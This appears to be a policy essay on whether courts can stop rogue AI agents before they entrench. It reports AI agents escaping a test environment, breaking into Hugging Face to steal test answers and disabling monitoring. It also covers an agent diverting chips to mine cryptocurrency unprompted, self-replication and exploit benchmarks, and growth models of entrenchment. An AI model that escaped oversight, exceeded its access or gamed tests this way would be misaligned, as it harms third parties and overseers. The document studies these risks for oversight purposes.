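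The models may have been trained on accounts of these thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that thieves robbed after 1 March 2025, too late to appear in most of the models' training data. Three models, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, together broke 19 of these contracts for up to $4.6 million.

In a harder test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 another 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218. This test gives a better idea of what such an agent could have earned in late 2025 than the $550 million does, because thieves had already shown that each of the 405 older contracts was worth robbing.

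The income would also be uneven. In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou (2025) built an agent that carried out 26 successful simulated attacks worth $9.33 million. One attack accounted for $8.59 million (92 percent). An agent might earn almost nothing from searching thousands of contracts and then find one that pays for years of work.

Gervais and Zhou also used past attacks to estimate how delay affects a thief's chance of success. They put it at 86 to 89 percent for an attacker who spots a flaw at once and 6 to 21 percent for one who is a week late. A late attacker may find that other thieves have taken the money or that the owners have repaired the contract, so defenders also gain financially from acting quickly.

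Newer models are much better at these attacks. In *EVMbench* (2026), a test by OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72 percent of the flawed contracts, compared with 32 percent for GPT-5, released six months earlier. The contracts came mostly from professional security reviews and the attacks took place on a private blockchain, so the result doesn't measure how much money could have been stolen on the real one.

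### Copying themselves and finding resources

An agent with stolen money still depends on somebody's computers. If the developer or cloud provider switches them off, the agent stops. An agent that could copy itself to other machines and pay for them would be much harder to stop.

*RepliBench* (2025), by Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI, divides self-replication into several abilities: obtaining a copy of the model's weights, installing it on new machines, getting money or computing power to run it, and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could rent cloud computers in a simulation and copy weights from behind simple security. It had more trouble with the identity checks that real providers use and with setting up copies that would last.

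Success rates on AISI's replication tasks rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These tasks test simplified parts of replication in controlled settings. An agent with a 60 percent chance of success at each task and no second attempts would complete four in a row about 13 percent of the time. The tests also measure whether an agent can do these things when asked, not whether it would try to do them unprompted.

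The copying could be quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over 13 minutes. But running the model would require 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. If an agent rented 16 such chips at $3 an hour each, an illustrative price, it would spend $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month. The $218 profit from the smart-contract search would cover about four and a half hours.

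An agent might instead use computers that it does not pay for. Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Let It Flow* that ROME, an agent they were training at the Chinese company Alibaba, diverted some of the company's chips to mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to. The company's firewall flagged the activity. The agent was using chips inside the company that was training it, so it had not escaped, and the company could stop the mining once it knew.

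AI agents have been slower at earning money honestly. In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent sold some goods below cost, gave away discounts and lost money. Later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped making losses, but it still depended on people to carry stock and fill the shelves.

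The evidence on lasting gains therefore mostly covers separate steps. Agents have found money in simulations, copied files in tests and diverted chips inside a company. None of these studies measures how long an agent would take to do all three in the real world and keep what it gained. That time matters most for judging when a legal remedy would come too late.

### What slows agents down

Identity checks are one obstacle, because banks, exchanges and cloud providers often ask for documents or a live picture before they open an account. A thief can buy an account from someone who has already passed the checks, like the student mentioned earlier who lent one out, and an agent with money could presumably do the same. But each person involved adds delay and is a possible witness.

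Banks can also hold a payment after the agent has sent it. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. That delay is longer than any of the measured runs on Zero Energy, but it doesn't help when the money is on a blockchain, where a transfer doesn't go through a bank and usually becomes final within minutes.

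AI chips are scarce and expensive, and somebody has to install them. An agent can rent a computer in minutes if a provider has one free, but it cannot build a data centre with software alone. Elon Musk's xAI took 122 days to get its first large data centre in Memphis running, which people in the industry regarded as extraordinarily fast. Amazon waited about as long for its injunction, so an agent that needed its own buildings, power supply and workers would move at roughly the pace of the courts.

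Long tasks also use a lot of computing, because AI models process text in small units called tokens and longer tasks need more of them. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task would take a person. A task that would take a person an hour takes millions of tokens, and a week-long task takes billions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. At the same pace and price, a billion tokens would take just under nine days and cost about $2,300. The cost would hardly deter a serious criminal, but nine days would give defenders more time. Several agents working in parallel could finish sooner if the work divides easily.

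Errors slow agents down too. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right, it will complete 32 steps without a mistake about 72 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, this falls to 19 percent. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic, but they show why a small improvement in reliability can greatly increase the number of completed campaigns.

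An agent can also try again after failing. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. If that was its true success rate and attempts were independent, ten more would have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. Failed attempts in a simulation use only tokens, but on a real network each one gives somebody another chance to notice the intruder, change the passwords and disconnect the machines.

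Most of these limits depend on people or companies that can refuse. An agent that needs a bank account, a rented computer or a delivery has to deal with a business that is subject to court orders. The agent can avoid some of these limits by stealing cryptocurrency and using hijacked computers, but it then has to keep the rightful owners and investigators from recovering them.

The table below lists the main measurements. The times come from different kinds of tasks, so adding them up would not give the length of a complete attack.

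| Activity | Measured time | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving one reverse-engineering task | 10 minutes 22 seconds | AISI test of GPT-5.5 | Digital Today |
| Taking over a hardened simulated network, fastest run | 5 hours 18 minutes | GPT-6.2 Astra; no security team, safeguards off | Engadget |
| The same, median run | 15.4 hours (GPT-6.2 Astra); 42.6 hours (GPT-6 Astra) | As above | Help Net Security |
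| Exploiting a flaw in a smart contract | Within a one-hour limit | Private copies of blockchains | Anthropic |
| First movement of stolen cryptocurrency, fastest case | 4 seconds | Real thefts, early 2025; thieves using prepared software | Global Ledger |
| Complete laundering, fastest case | Under 3 minutes | As above | Global Ledger |
| Converting 83 percent of the stolen Bybit ether into bitcoin | 11 days | Real theft by human hackers | Ben Zhou of Bybit |
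| Laundering the proceeds of a large theft | About 45 days | North Korean groups | Chainalysis |
| Self-replication tasks | No time; success rose from under 5 to over 60 percent in two years | Simplified tasks in controlled settings | AISI |

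## What happened when AI agents attacked Hugging Face and the law responded?

Hugging Face stopped the attack itself, about two and a half days after OpenAI's agents broke in. No court helped to stop the agents, and OpenAI had already begun shutting them down by the time anyone knew whose they were. California sued OpenAI 126 days after the attack ended, a delay roughly 50 times as long as the attack.

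OpenAI was using an exercise called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products carry. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, but they left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers in its files. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to the prototype. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told readers that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

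### Warnings before the attack

The first known probing of Hugging Face took place on 13 May, two months before the attack. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the traces months later. He told Reuters that agents had taken over two users' accounts and used them to test the site for weaknesses (*OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, The Straits Times). Two outside experts agreed that this looked like the work of OpenAI's agents, though the researchers found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. OpenAI had already disclosed that an agent used one person's login credential on 13 May to look for a file, but the researchers think the probing went further.

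OpenAI had clearer warnings of its own. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and the employees on call advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

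Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts in hindsight that some of them could have led to an earlier response. It also says the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe, so better detection was available but not in use.

The decision was harder for the staff on call than it looks in hindsight, because a test of hacking ability is likely to set off security alarms even when nothing has gone wrong. But they knew which agents were responsible and could have stopped the run without asking a court. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, so it was probably one of the best chances to prevent it.

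### Two and a half days

According to OpenAI's log, agents first obtained internal information from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Later that day they began running their own commands on one machine, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. It puts the last action at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was 57 hours and 36 minutes after the first action. Hugging Face estimated the time inside its systems at "roughly two and a half days", in a passage that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

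Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, starting on 9 July with the agents' preparations elsewhere. On 11 July alone the agents took 7,677 actions, an average of more than five a minute. A person who spent one minute reviewing each of that day's actions would have needed 128 hours.

California puts the number of agents in the attack at about 700. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 in the wider episode between 7 and 13 July, which also includes activity inside OpenAI.

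The agents did less damage than their access would have allowed. They opened five datasets containing solutions to security exercises, and OpenAI says they also downloaded four private collections of source code. Hugging Face found no changes to the models, datasets and software that its customers use. Hugging Face had an interest in reassuring those customers, but OpenAI reconstructed the attack from its own records and reports similar dates.

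### Finding the source

Hugging Face told the public about the break-in on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had reported the attack to law enforcement and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out. The company did not know which model the agents used.

Hugging Face used AI to analyze the attack records and estimated that this took hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards, which were meant to slow attackers, blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. This briefly delayed the company, which switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers.

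OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its own systems. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's cloud systems.

OpenAI says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and its investigators had found one of OpenAI's internal addresses. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

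Hugging Face had therefore ended the break-in by closing its own network, without knowing who was responsible. But this did not stop the agents at their source, and OpenAI was still running the same kind of test six days later. OpenAI then needed more time to shut everything down, even though it controlled the computers, the models and the staff. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the prototype's family of models had stopped, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version.

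### The official response

Officials responded in several places at once. The table counts the days from the end of the attack on 13 July.

| Official step | Date in 2026 | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fifteen state attorneys general ask OpenAI to preserve records | Reported 4 August | 22 |
| Alabama issues a subpoena | August | 19 to 49 |
| California opens an investigation | Reported 6 September | 55 |
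| Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | 9 September | 58 |
| The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirms an industry-wide probe | 30 September | 79 |
| California serves a subpoena | October | 80 to 110 |
| California sues | 16 November | 126 |

Every step before the lawsuit was meant to obtain or preserve information. A subpoena compels the recipient to hand over documents or testify, and a request to preserve records is meant to keep evidence from being lost. Neither requires a company to change how it tests its models.

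The states also had to establish basic facts. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the model was a prototype that only a small number of its staff used. "Released" may be loose wording, but the difference matters to a court because rules about products on sale may not cover a company's internal test.

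The FTC probe may not have been a response to the attack, since it reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. An official confirmed the probe to Reuters on 30 September.

California started with an advantage because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had helped to clear OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a Politico report in which Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The 55 days in the table therefore probably overstate how long California took to begin work.

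None of these steps was a criminal charge. On 3 August, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that Amazon used against Perplexity. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of control. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released the worm in 1988, and it spread across much of the early internet. Prosecutors charged him about nine months later, and a jury convicted him in January 1990.

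But Morris deliberately sent his program to other people's computers, even if he did not mean to cause so much trouble. The appeals court upheld his conviction because he intended the unauthorised access, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the damage. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test environment, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company intended the access, or persuade a court to attribute an agent's intention to the company. A criminal case might therefore take longer than California's civil one.

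### California's lawsuit

Bonta filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court on Monday 16 November, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first of the suit's two claims relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.

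The second claim is public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger from OpenAI's testing outweighs its social value.

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the figure comes from OpenAI, which told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies.

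California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and return money or property that it gained unfairly. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

The penalty would depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents and held both defendants liable for each, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions, the total would be $88 million. Counting each person misled by a safety claim could produce an even higher total. For a company of OpenAI's size, a $400,000 penalty would probably matter much less than an order to change how it tests models.

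OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said in a statement reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the agents' behaviour and would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI also points to its published reports and stronger safeguards.

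These allegations have not been tested in court. The evidence that OpenAI missed warnings is fairly strong, because much of it comes from the company itself. The legal claims look less certain. The July attack directly affected only a few organisations, so the nuisance claim may depend on persuading a judge that the risk of further attacks is itself a harm to the public. Pusateri's point that other laboratories face the same problem is not a defence to either claim, but it could matter if the judge has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done.

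A decision could also be a long way off. If the case took as long to reach trial as the median federal civil trial, it would go to trial in September 2029. State courts have their own timetables, and the parties could settle before then.

### Which part of the response took longest?

Hugging Face's problem was detection. According to noze, several of its security tools picked up signals, but the company did not combine them into one picture while the attack was under way. The attack also began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company did not need to identify the attacker or get a court order to cut off its own network.

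The legal response had a different bottleneck, authorisation, which took by far the longest. Attribution was complete on 20 July, seven days after the attack ended. California took another 119 days to ask a court for an order, and the lawsuit only started the formal process of obtaining authorisation.

The ratio of 50 to one is accurate for the dates, but it compares two different things. California was trying to prevent the next attack and penalise OpenAI for its conduct, not to stop an attack that had ended in July. The 126 days were also quick by the usual standards of legal process. Prosecutors took about three times as long to indict the Peraire-Bueno brothers.

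OpenAI's cooperation probably helped California. The company announced its involvement the day after discovering it, published a technical report on 26 August and told Bonta's office about other incidents. A criminal group would have done none of this. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might still have traced the attack through the internal address its investigators found, but the states would have had much less evidence.

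### Medicare and RubyGems

Two other incidents involving OpenAI's agents came to light much more slowly. On 18 June, agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. IBTimes UK reports that California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

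For most of those 84 days, OpenAI had not detected the access. It learned of it in August, and the government did not find out for another 10 to 40 days, depending on the exact date. During that time, the company could investigate, but the government, which had to protect the portal, could not respond. European data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data. A similar deadline here would have required a report by 3 September at the latest, and possibly in the first days of August.

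The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, traced malicious activity on RubyGems, a public repository of software packages for the Ruby programming language, to OpenAI's agents. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised this only after the group's discovery, according to The Straits Times. The sources are anonymous, so their account is weaker evidence than the dates in OpenAI's own report. But outside researchers also found the May probing of Hugging Face and activity on a dormant German wiki.

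These discoveries suggest that the Hugging Face case was unusually easy to attribute. Hugging Face had a security team and detailed records, and it made a public announcement that OpenAI could compare with its own findings. The owner of an abandoned wiki may have none of these advantages. No one knows how many incidents remain undiscovered, so the known response times probably leave out some of the longest.

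Wiedermann-Moeller thinks earlier detection would have made the largest difference. "Imagine if they caught this behaviour in May," he told Reuters. But OpenAI noticed unusual activity in June and let the test continue, so someone would also have had to recognise that the activity was dangerous and decide to stop it.

### What could a faster court have done?

Suppose a judge had been available at any hour in July and able to issue an order within an hour of a request. On Saturday 11 July, the agents were already inside Hugging Face, but the company had not yet connected the signs of an attack, so it had no reason to ask for an order. By Monday afternoon it knew about the attack and had cut off the agents, but it could not name a defendant. It might have wanted an order against one of the outside services the agents had used, if that service had refused to help.

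Hugging Face could name OpenAI on 20 July, the day after OpenAI began stopping the tests. Even an immediate court order would probably have demanded what the company was already doing. An order in May or June could have prevented the attack, but only OpenAI could see what its agents were doing, and it could have stopped them without a court order.

A fast court order might have been more useful after 21 July. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and set its own conditions for restarting its models. A court could have made the pause binding and required an independent expert to check the new safeguards before work resumed. Some legislators want to give officials comparable powers through "kill switch" bills.

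According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. If OpenAI's internal controls were still failing after July, a binding order issued that summer might have reduced the risk while the states gathered evidence.

But a judge in late July would have had little information. OpenAI had not published its technical report, Redwood Research and METR had not published their independent investigation, and Hugging Face's detailed timeline appeared only on 27 July. The judge would have had to rely heavily on OpenAI to explain what had gone wrong and which tests were safe to continue. Too narrow an order might have missed the dangerous tests, while a very broad one could have stopped work to find and repair the flaws.

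## When does a slow remedy come too late?

California could sue OpenAI 126 days after the Hugging Face attack because the company still had the same assets and staff within reach as in July and still had to obey Californian courts. A late court order can change how such a defendant behaves, but it would achieve nothing against an actor that had used those months to make itself impossible for anyone to remove.

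Legal action can disable a harmful actor only if the response time is shorter than the time to entrenchment, the point at which nobody can remove the actor without unacceptable losses. Both periods start at the first harmful act. A court that takes three years is fast enough if entrenchment would take ten, but even a one-day response is too slow if entrenchment takes an hour.

Whether a slow remedy comes too late depends on how much disruption people will accept to stop an agent. A government might readily switch off a data centre, but hesitate if several hospitals relied on it.

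### Why slow law works on people and firms

Most human defendants would take so long to entrench themselves that a court can ignore the risk. A person has one body and cannot copy it. Sarao was still in London when police arrested him almost five years after the 2010 crash. Some fugitives escape, but hiding takes money and effort and usually leaves them less able to do harm.

Companies are easier to find. They have offices, customers and bank accounts, and most would lose much of their value by leaving the countries where they earn their money. The European Commission's case against Google lasted almost 14 years. Over that time, Google's annual revenue grew about twelvefold, doubling roughly every four years, which is very fast for a large company. Google was still within the court's reach at the end, and could still pay the fine.

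The state also normally stays stronger than the defendant. In October 2019, Mexican security forces captured Ovidio Guzmán, a son of the drug trafficker known as El Chapo, in the city of Culiacán. Gunmen from his cartel attacked the city, and the government released him within hours. That afternoon, the cartel could do more harm than the government would accept to keep him in custody. But the cartel could not keep that advantage indefinitely. Soldiers captured Guzmán again in January 2023, and Mexico extradited him to the United States that September.

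A slow remedy can come too late when delay lets the defendant gain the stronger position. Ordinary lawsuits work on the assumption that the state will stay stronger. Coup plotters may be tried for treason if they fail, but once they take power they appoint the judges. Companies can entrench themselves more mildly if their products become too useful to ban, as Wilf-Townsend argues about AI.

### An illustrative growth example

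Suppose a rogue AI, meaning an AI system outside the control of its developer and operator, starts with $10,000 in stolen cryptocurrency and doubles its holdings at regular intervals. I made up this example to show how growth and delay interact. Nobody has measured an agent growing like this, and the agents in the experiments described earlier earned very little or lost money.

If an agent's holdings double every T days, they grow by a factor of 2^(R/T) during a response time of R days. Amazon waited 125 days for its first injunction against Perplexity. In that time, an agent that started with $10,000 and doubled its holdings every week would have about $2.4 billion, after almost 18 doublings. If it doubled them every 30 days, it would have about $180,000, after just over four doublings. If somebody stopped the agent that doubles weekly after one day, it would have about $11,000.

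The time to entrenchment depends on how much the agent needs. If it needs 1,000 times its starting holdings, those holdings must double about ten times. Doubling weekly, the agent reaches that level in 70 days, so a 125-day response is too late. Doubling every 30 days, it takes 299 days, and the response arrives almost six months before then.

If entrenchment instead required a million times the starting holdings, an agent that doubles its holdings every week would need 140 days to get there, and the 125-day response would arrive about two weeks before that. Raising the threshold a thousandfold only doubles the time available. Slowing the agent's growth helps more, because an agent that takes twice as long to double its holdings takes twice as long to reach any threshold.

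The agent's holdings cannot keep doubling forever, however. It may run out of badly protected money to steal, computers to rent or people willing to deal with it. The logistic curve is a simple way to include such a limit, with growth that is nearly exponential at first and slows as holdings approach a ceiling. If the ceiling is K times the starting amount, holdings after R days are K / (1 + (K − 1) / 2^(R/T)) times the starting amount. The table below compares the results.

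| Doubling time | Response time | No ceiling | Ceiling at 1,000 times the start | Ceiling at 20 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 125 days | About 237,000-fold | 996-fold | 20-fold |
| 30 days | 125 days | 18-fold | 18-fold | 9.7-fold |
| 7 days | 1 day | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |

A ceiling of 1,000 times its starting holdings greatly reduces what the agent that doubles weekly ends up with, but whether it prevents entrenchment depends on how much the agent needs to become entrenched. If it needs 10,000 times its starting holdings, it never becomes entrenched, however long a court takes. If it needs only 100 times, the ceiling delays entrenchment only from about day 47 to about day 48.

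A ceiling on what an agent can accumulate also reduces the benefit of a modestly faster response. Without a ceiling, responding in 100 days instead of 125 would leave an agent whose holdings double every week with about a twelfth as much. With a ceiling of 1,000 times its starting holdings, the same change would only reduce its total from 996 times the starting amount to 952, because it would already be near the ceiling by day 100.

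The ceiling could also move. Better abilities would raise it by letting the agent break into targets it could not reach before. Victims could lower it by repairing their systems, and chip suppliers could lower it by checking their customers more carefully once they knew a rogue AI was looking for computers.

### Where the days go

The 125-day delay in the example combines several stages, which may differ greatly in length. Suppose detection takes 90 days, attribution 20, authorisation 14 and execution one. If a judge could grant the order instantly, the response would still take 111 days. An agent whose holdings double every week, with no ceiling, would reach about 59,000 times its starting holdings instead of 237,000. Halving the detection time instead would cut the response to 80 days and the growth to about 2,800-fold.

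At the weekly rate, saving a day in any part of the response reduces the agent's final holdings by about 9 percent. But the court can save at most 14 days here, while the agent operates unnoticed for 90.

In reality, when someone detects the agent probably depends on what it is doing. After 90 days, an agent that doubles its holdings every week would already have about $74 million, and somebody would probably have noticed the missing money before then. Suppose instead that a victim notices when the agent has 100 times its starting holdings, on about day 47. The remaining 35 days allow five more doublings, so the agent ends with 3,200 times its starting holdings. An instant court order would reduce this to 800 times.

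Rapid growth may expose an agent, while slow growth may go unnoticed but leaves more time to respond. The worst case for a court is an agent that grows quickly without being noticed, for instance by taking small amounts from many victims who never compare their losses.

### Can a late penalty deter a developer?

Even if nobody can stop a rogue AI in time, the law might still prevent people from creating one. A developer can weigh a future penalty against the cost of precautions, and it expects to have money and a business to lose when the penalty comes.

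The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, separates three features of punishment: how certain it is, how severe it is, and how quickly it follows the offence. He concludes from the research that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. He finds the effect of speed ambiguous even in theory, because anyone would rather pay a fine later, but someone facing prison may reasonably want to get it over with.

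AI developers mostly face fines and orders, so delay weakens the threat to them, though perhaps by less than one might expect. If a company can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a $10 million fine that it is certain to pay in three years is equivalent to one of about $7.5 million today, so the delay reduces the threat by a quarter. If the fine were immediate but the company had only a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $2.5 million, a reduction of three-quarters.

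*Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024) reports a survey of crime scholars in which 48 percent thought the speed of punishment played a major role in deterrence, but 57 percent said that evidence was scarce or that they knew of none. Dušek and Traxler tested whether swift punishment deters more, using speed cameras in Říčany, a Czech town near Prague. When the system started, missing approvals and a backlog delayed some tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers had software randomly choose which tickets went out within four days and which waited, typically for two to four weeks.

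Dušek and Traxler found that drivers were 34 to 44 percent less likely to speed after they received a ticket. They found no reliable difference in this effect between prompt and late tickets, though the scholars they had surveyed had predicted one. But drivers had no reason to slow down until the ticket arrived, so a prompt ticket still prevented some speeding.

When a ticket went out at least four weeks after the offence, the rate of on-time payment fell by 7 to 9 percent. The researchers think drivers took the delay as a sign that the town would also be slow to chase unpaid fines. A company dealing with a slow regulator might draw a similar conclusion.

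Studies of more serious offences give mixed results. *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, by Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, used data from 41 police areas in England and Wales between 1994 and 2008. The average time from offence to the end of court proceedings was 104 days for theft and 126 for burglary. Differences in this time significantly affected theft but not burglary or violence. Where police solved a larger share of cases, both theft and burglary fell.

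Supporters of swift punishment often cite Project HOPE, a programme in Hawaii that promised people on probation immediate and certain punishment for violations such as failing a drug test. Its early results were encouraging, but as Dušek and Traxler point out, the programme changed the certainty and severity of punishment as well as its speed. Later trials did not reproduce the early results.

None of this research involved AI companies, and a driver facing a $40 fine is a poor model for a firm whose product earns billions. Three months is also short compared with most litigation. But the findings suggest that a developer that expected to be caught could take a penalty seriously even if it came years later. The expectation of being caught is a weak point for AI agents, because outside researchers found several incidents that OpenAI had missed or not disclosed.

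The Czech result about timing applies more directly. A developer with unsafe testing practices may keep them until a court or regulator makes it change them, and its agents may cause further harm in the meantime.

### When the defendant cannot pay

A penalty deters a defendant only up to the amount the defendant can pay. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) weighs this limit when comparing lawsuits with safety rules as ways to control a danger. He also considers the chance that the person responsible is never sued, how much regulators know about the danger, and the cost of running each system.

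In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, modelled how limited assets affect the care people take. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In his model, the right amount of care minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of precautions, p(x) is the chance of an accident after taking them, and L is the loss. A risk-neutral person with assets of y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care.

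Suppose strict liability applies, so people pay for any accident they cause. A $5,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 20 percent to 10 percent. It would prevent an expected loss of $10,000, so it is worth taking. But someone with only $30,000 to lose would save just $3,000 in expected payments, so they would not take it.

Shavell shows that a negligence rule, under which only careless people pay, gives a stronger incentive to take care. In the same example, spending $5,000 on the precaution would remove the whole expected payment of $6,000, so the person would take it. But even this incentive fails if the person has less than $25,000 in assets. Shavell also finds that people with few assets have less reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that he would never have to bear.

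The largest AI developers could pay for most accidents, including a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but someone who runs an open-weight model on a few rented computers may have less than $30,000. No company could pay for a disaster that killed millions of people, so the expected penalty would be too small to deter even the richest developer.

An AI takeover is the extreme case. No company could pay for the loss, and there might be no court left to hear a claim. The prospect of paying damages would therefore give a developer's staff almost no extra reason to avoid a takeover, though they would still want to avoid one because they would suffer from it too.

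In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using regulation and lawsuits together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators may require the wrong precautions because they know too little about the risk, and lawsuits give people who know more a reason to do more than the rules require. This seems to fit AI development, where the company running a test usually knows far more about it than any official does. But using both means that some precautions must be compulsory before anyone has suffered harm.

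### Can a penalty deter an AI agent?

The discussion so far assumes that the threat applies to a person or company. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) asks whether the methods used to control human agents such as employees and brokers would also work on artificial ones. An employer can offer human agents rewards, monitor their work, and dismiss or sue them for misconduct.

Kolt finds problems with each method. Bonuses and fines work because people want money, but he quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's observation that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Prison has a similar problem, since an agent may not value its freedom. An agent may also do harm because it misunderstands an unfamiliar task, and a threat won't make it more competent.

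Kolt thinks that building agents to care about punishment could backfire. An agent with its own financial interests might put them ahead of its user's, which is the conflict that the law of agency tries to prevent among people. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

Agents are hard to monitor for the same reasons they are useful. People cannot keep up with many actions taken at machine speed, and they may not be able to tell whether an unusual action is a mistake or a clever solution. Kolt discusses using other AI agents as monitors but warns that they could fail in the same ways. Even when monitoring identifies misconduct, somebody still has to stop it.

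The last resort is to end the relationship, which for a software agent means switching it off. Kolt observes that this may be too disruptive if important services depend on the agent, and may fail if the agent can resist. He also discusses agents that create other agents to help them, so stopping the first might not be enough. OpenAI had a related difficulty after the Hugging Face attack, when it found another version of its prototype running ten days after the alert.

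Companies do not feel shame or fear prison either, yet the law can deter them. Kolt notes that the legal scholar Lawrence Solum made this comparison in 1992. But a company acts through directors and employees who do fear prison, and its owners lose money when it pays a fine. A rogue AI might have no such people behind it.

A stronger objection is that an agent may need money and computers to pursue almost any goal, even if it does not value them for their own sake. Kolt cites research on such power-seeking tendencies. A credible threat to seize these resources might therefore influence the agent. But the threat would work only if the agent expected to be caught and had more to gain by obeying than by hiding. An agent that expected developers to shut it down whatever it did would have nothing to gain by obeying.

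Legal deterrence is mainly useful before a developer loses control of an AI agent. A developer that expects to pay for a rogue AI's crimes has a reason to secure its systems. Once the agent is operating elsewhere, the developer may want to stop it but be unable to, and a larger fine would not help. An effective remedy then depends on somebody disabling the agent before it becomes entrenched.

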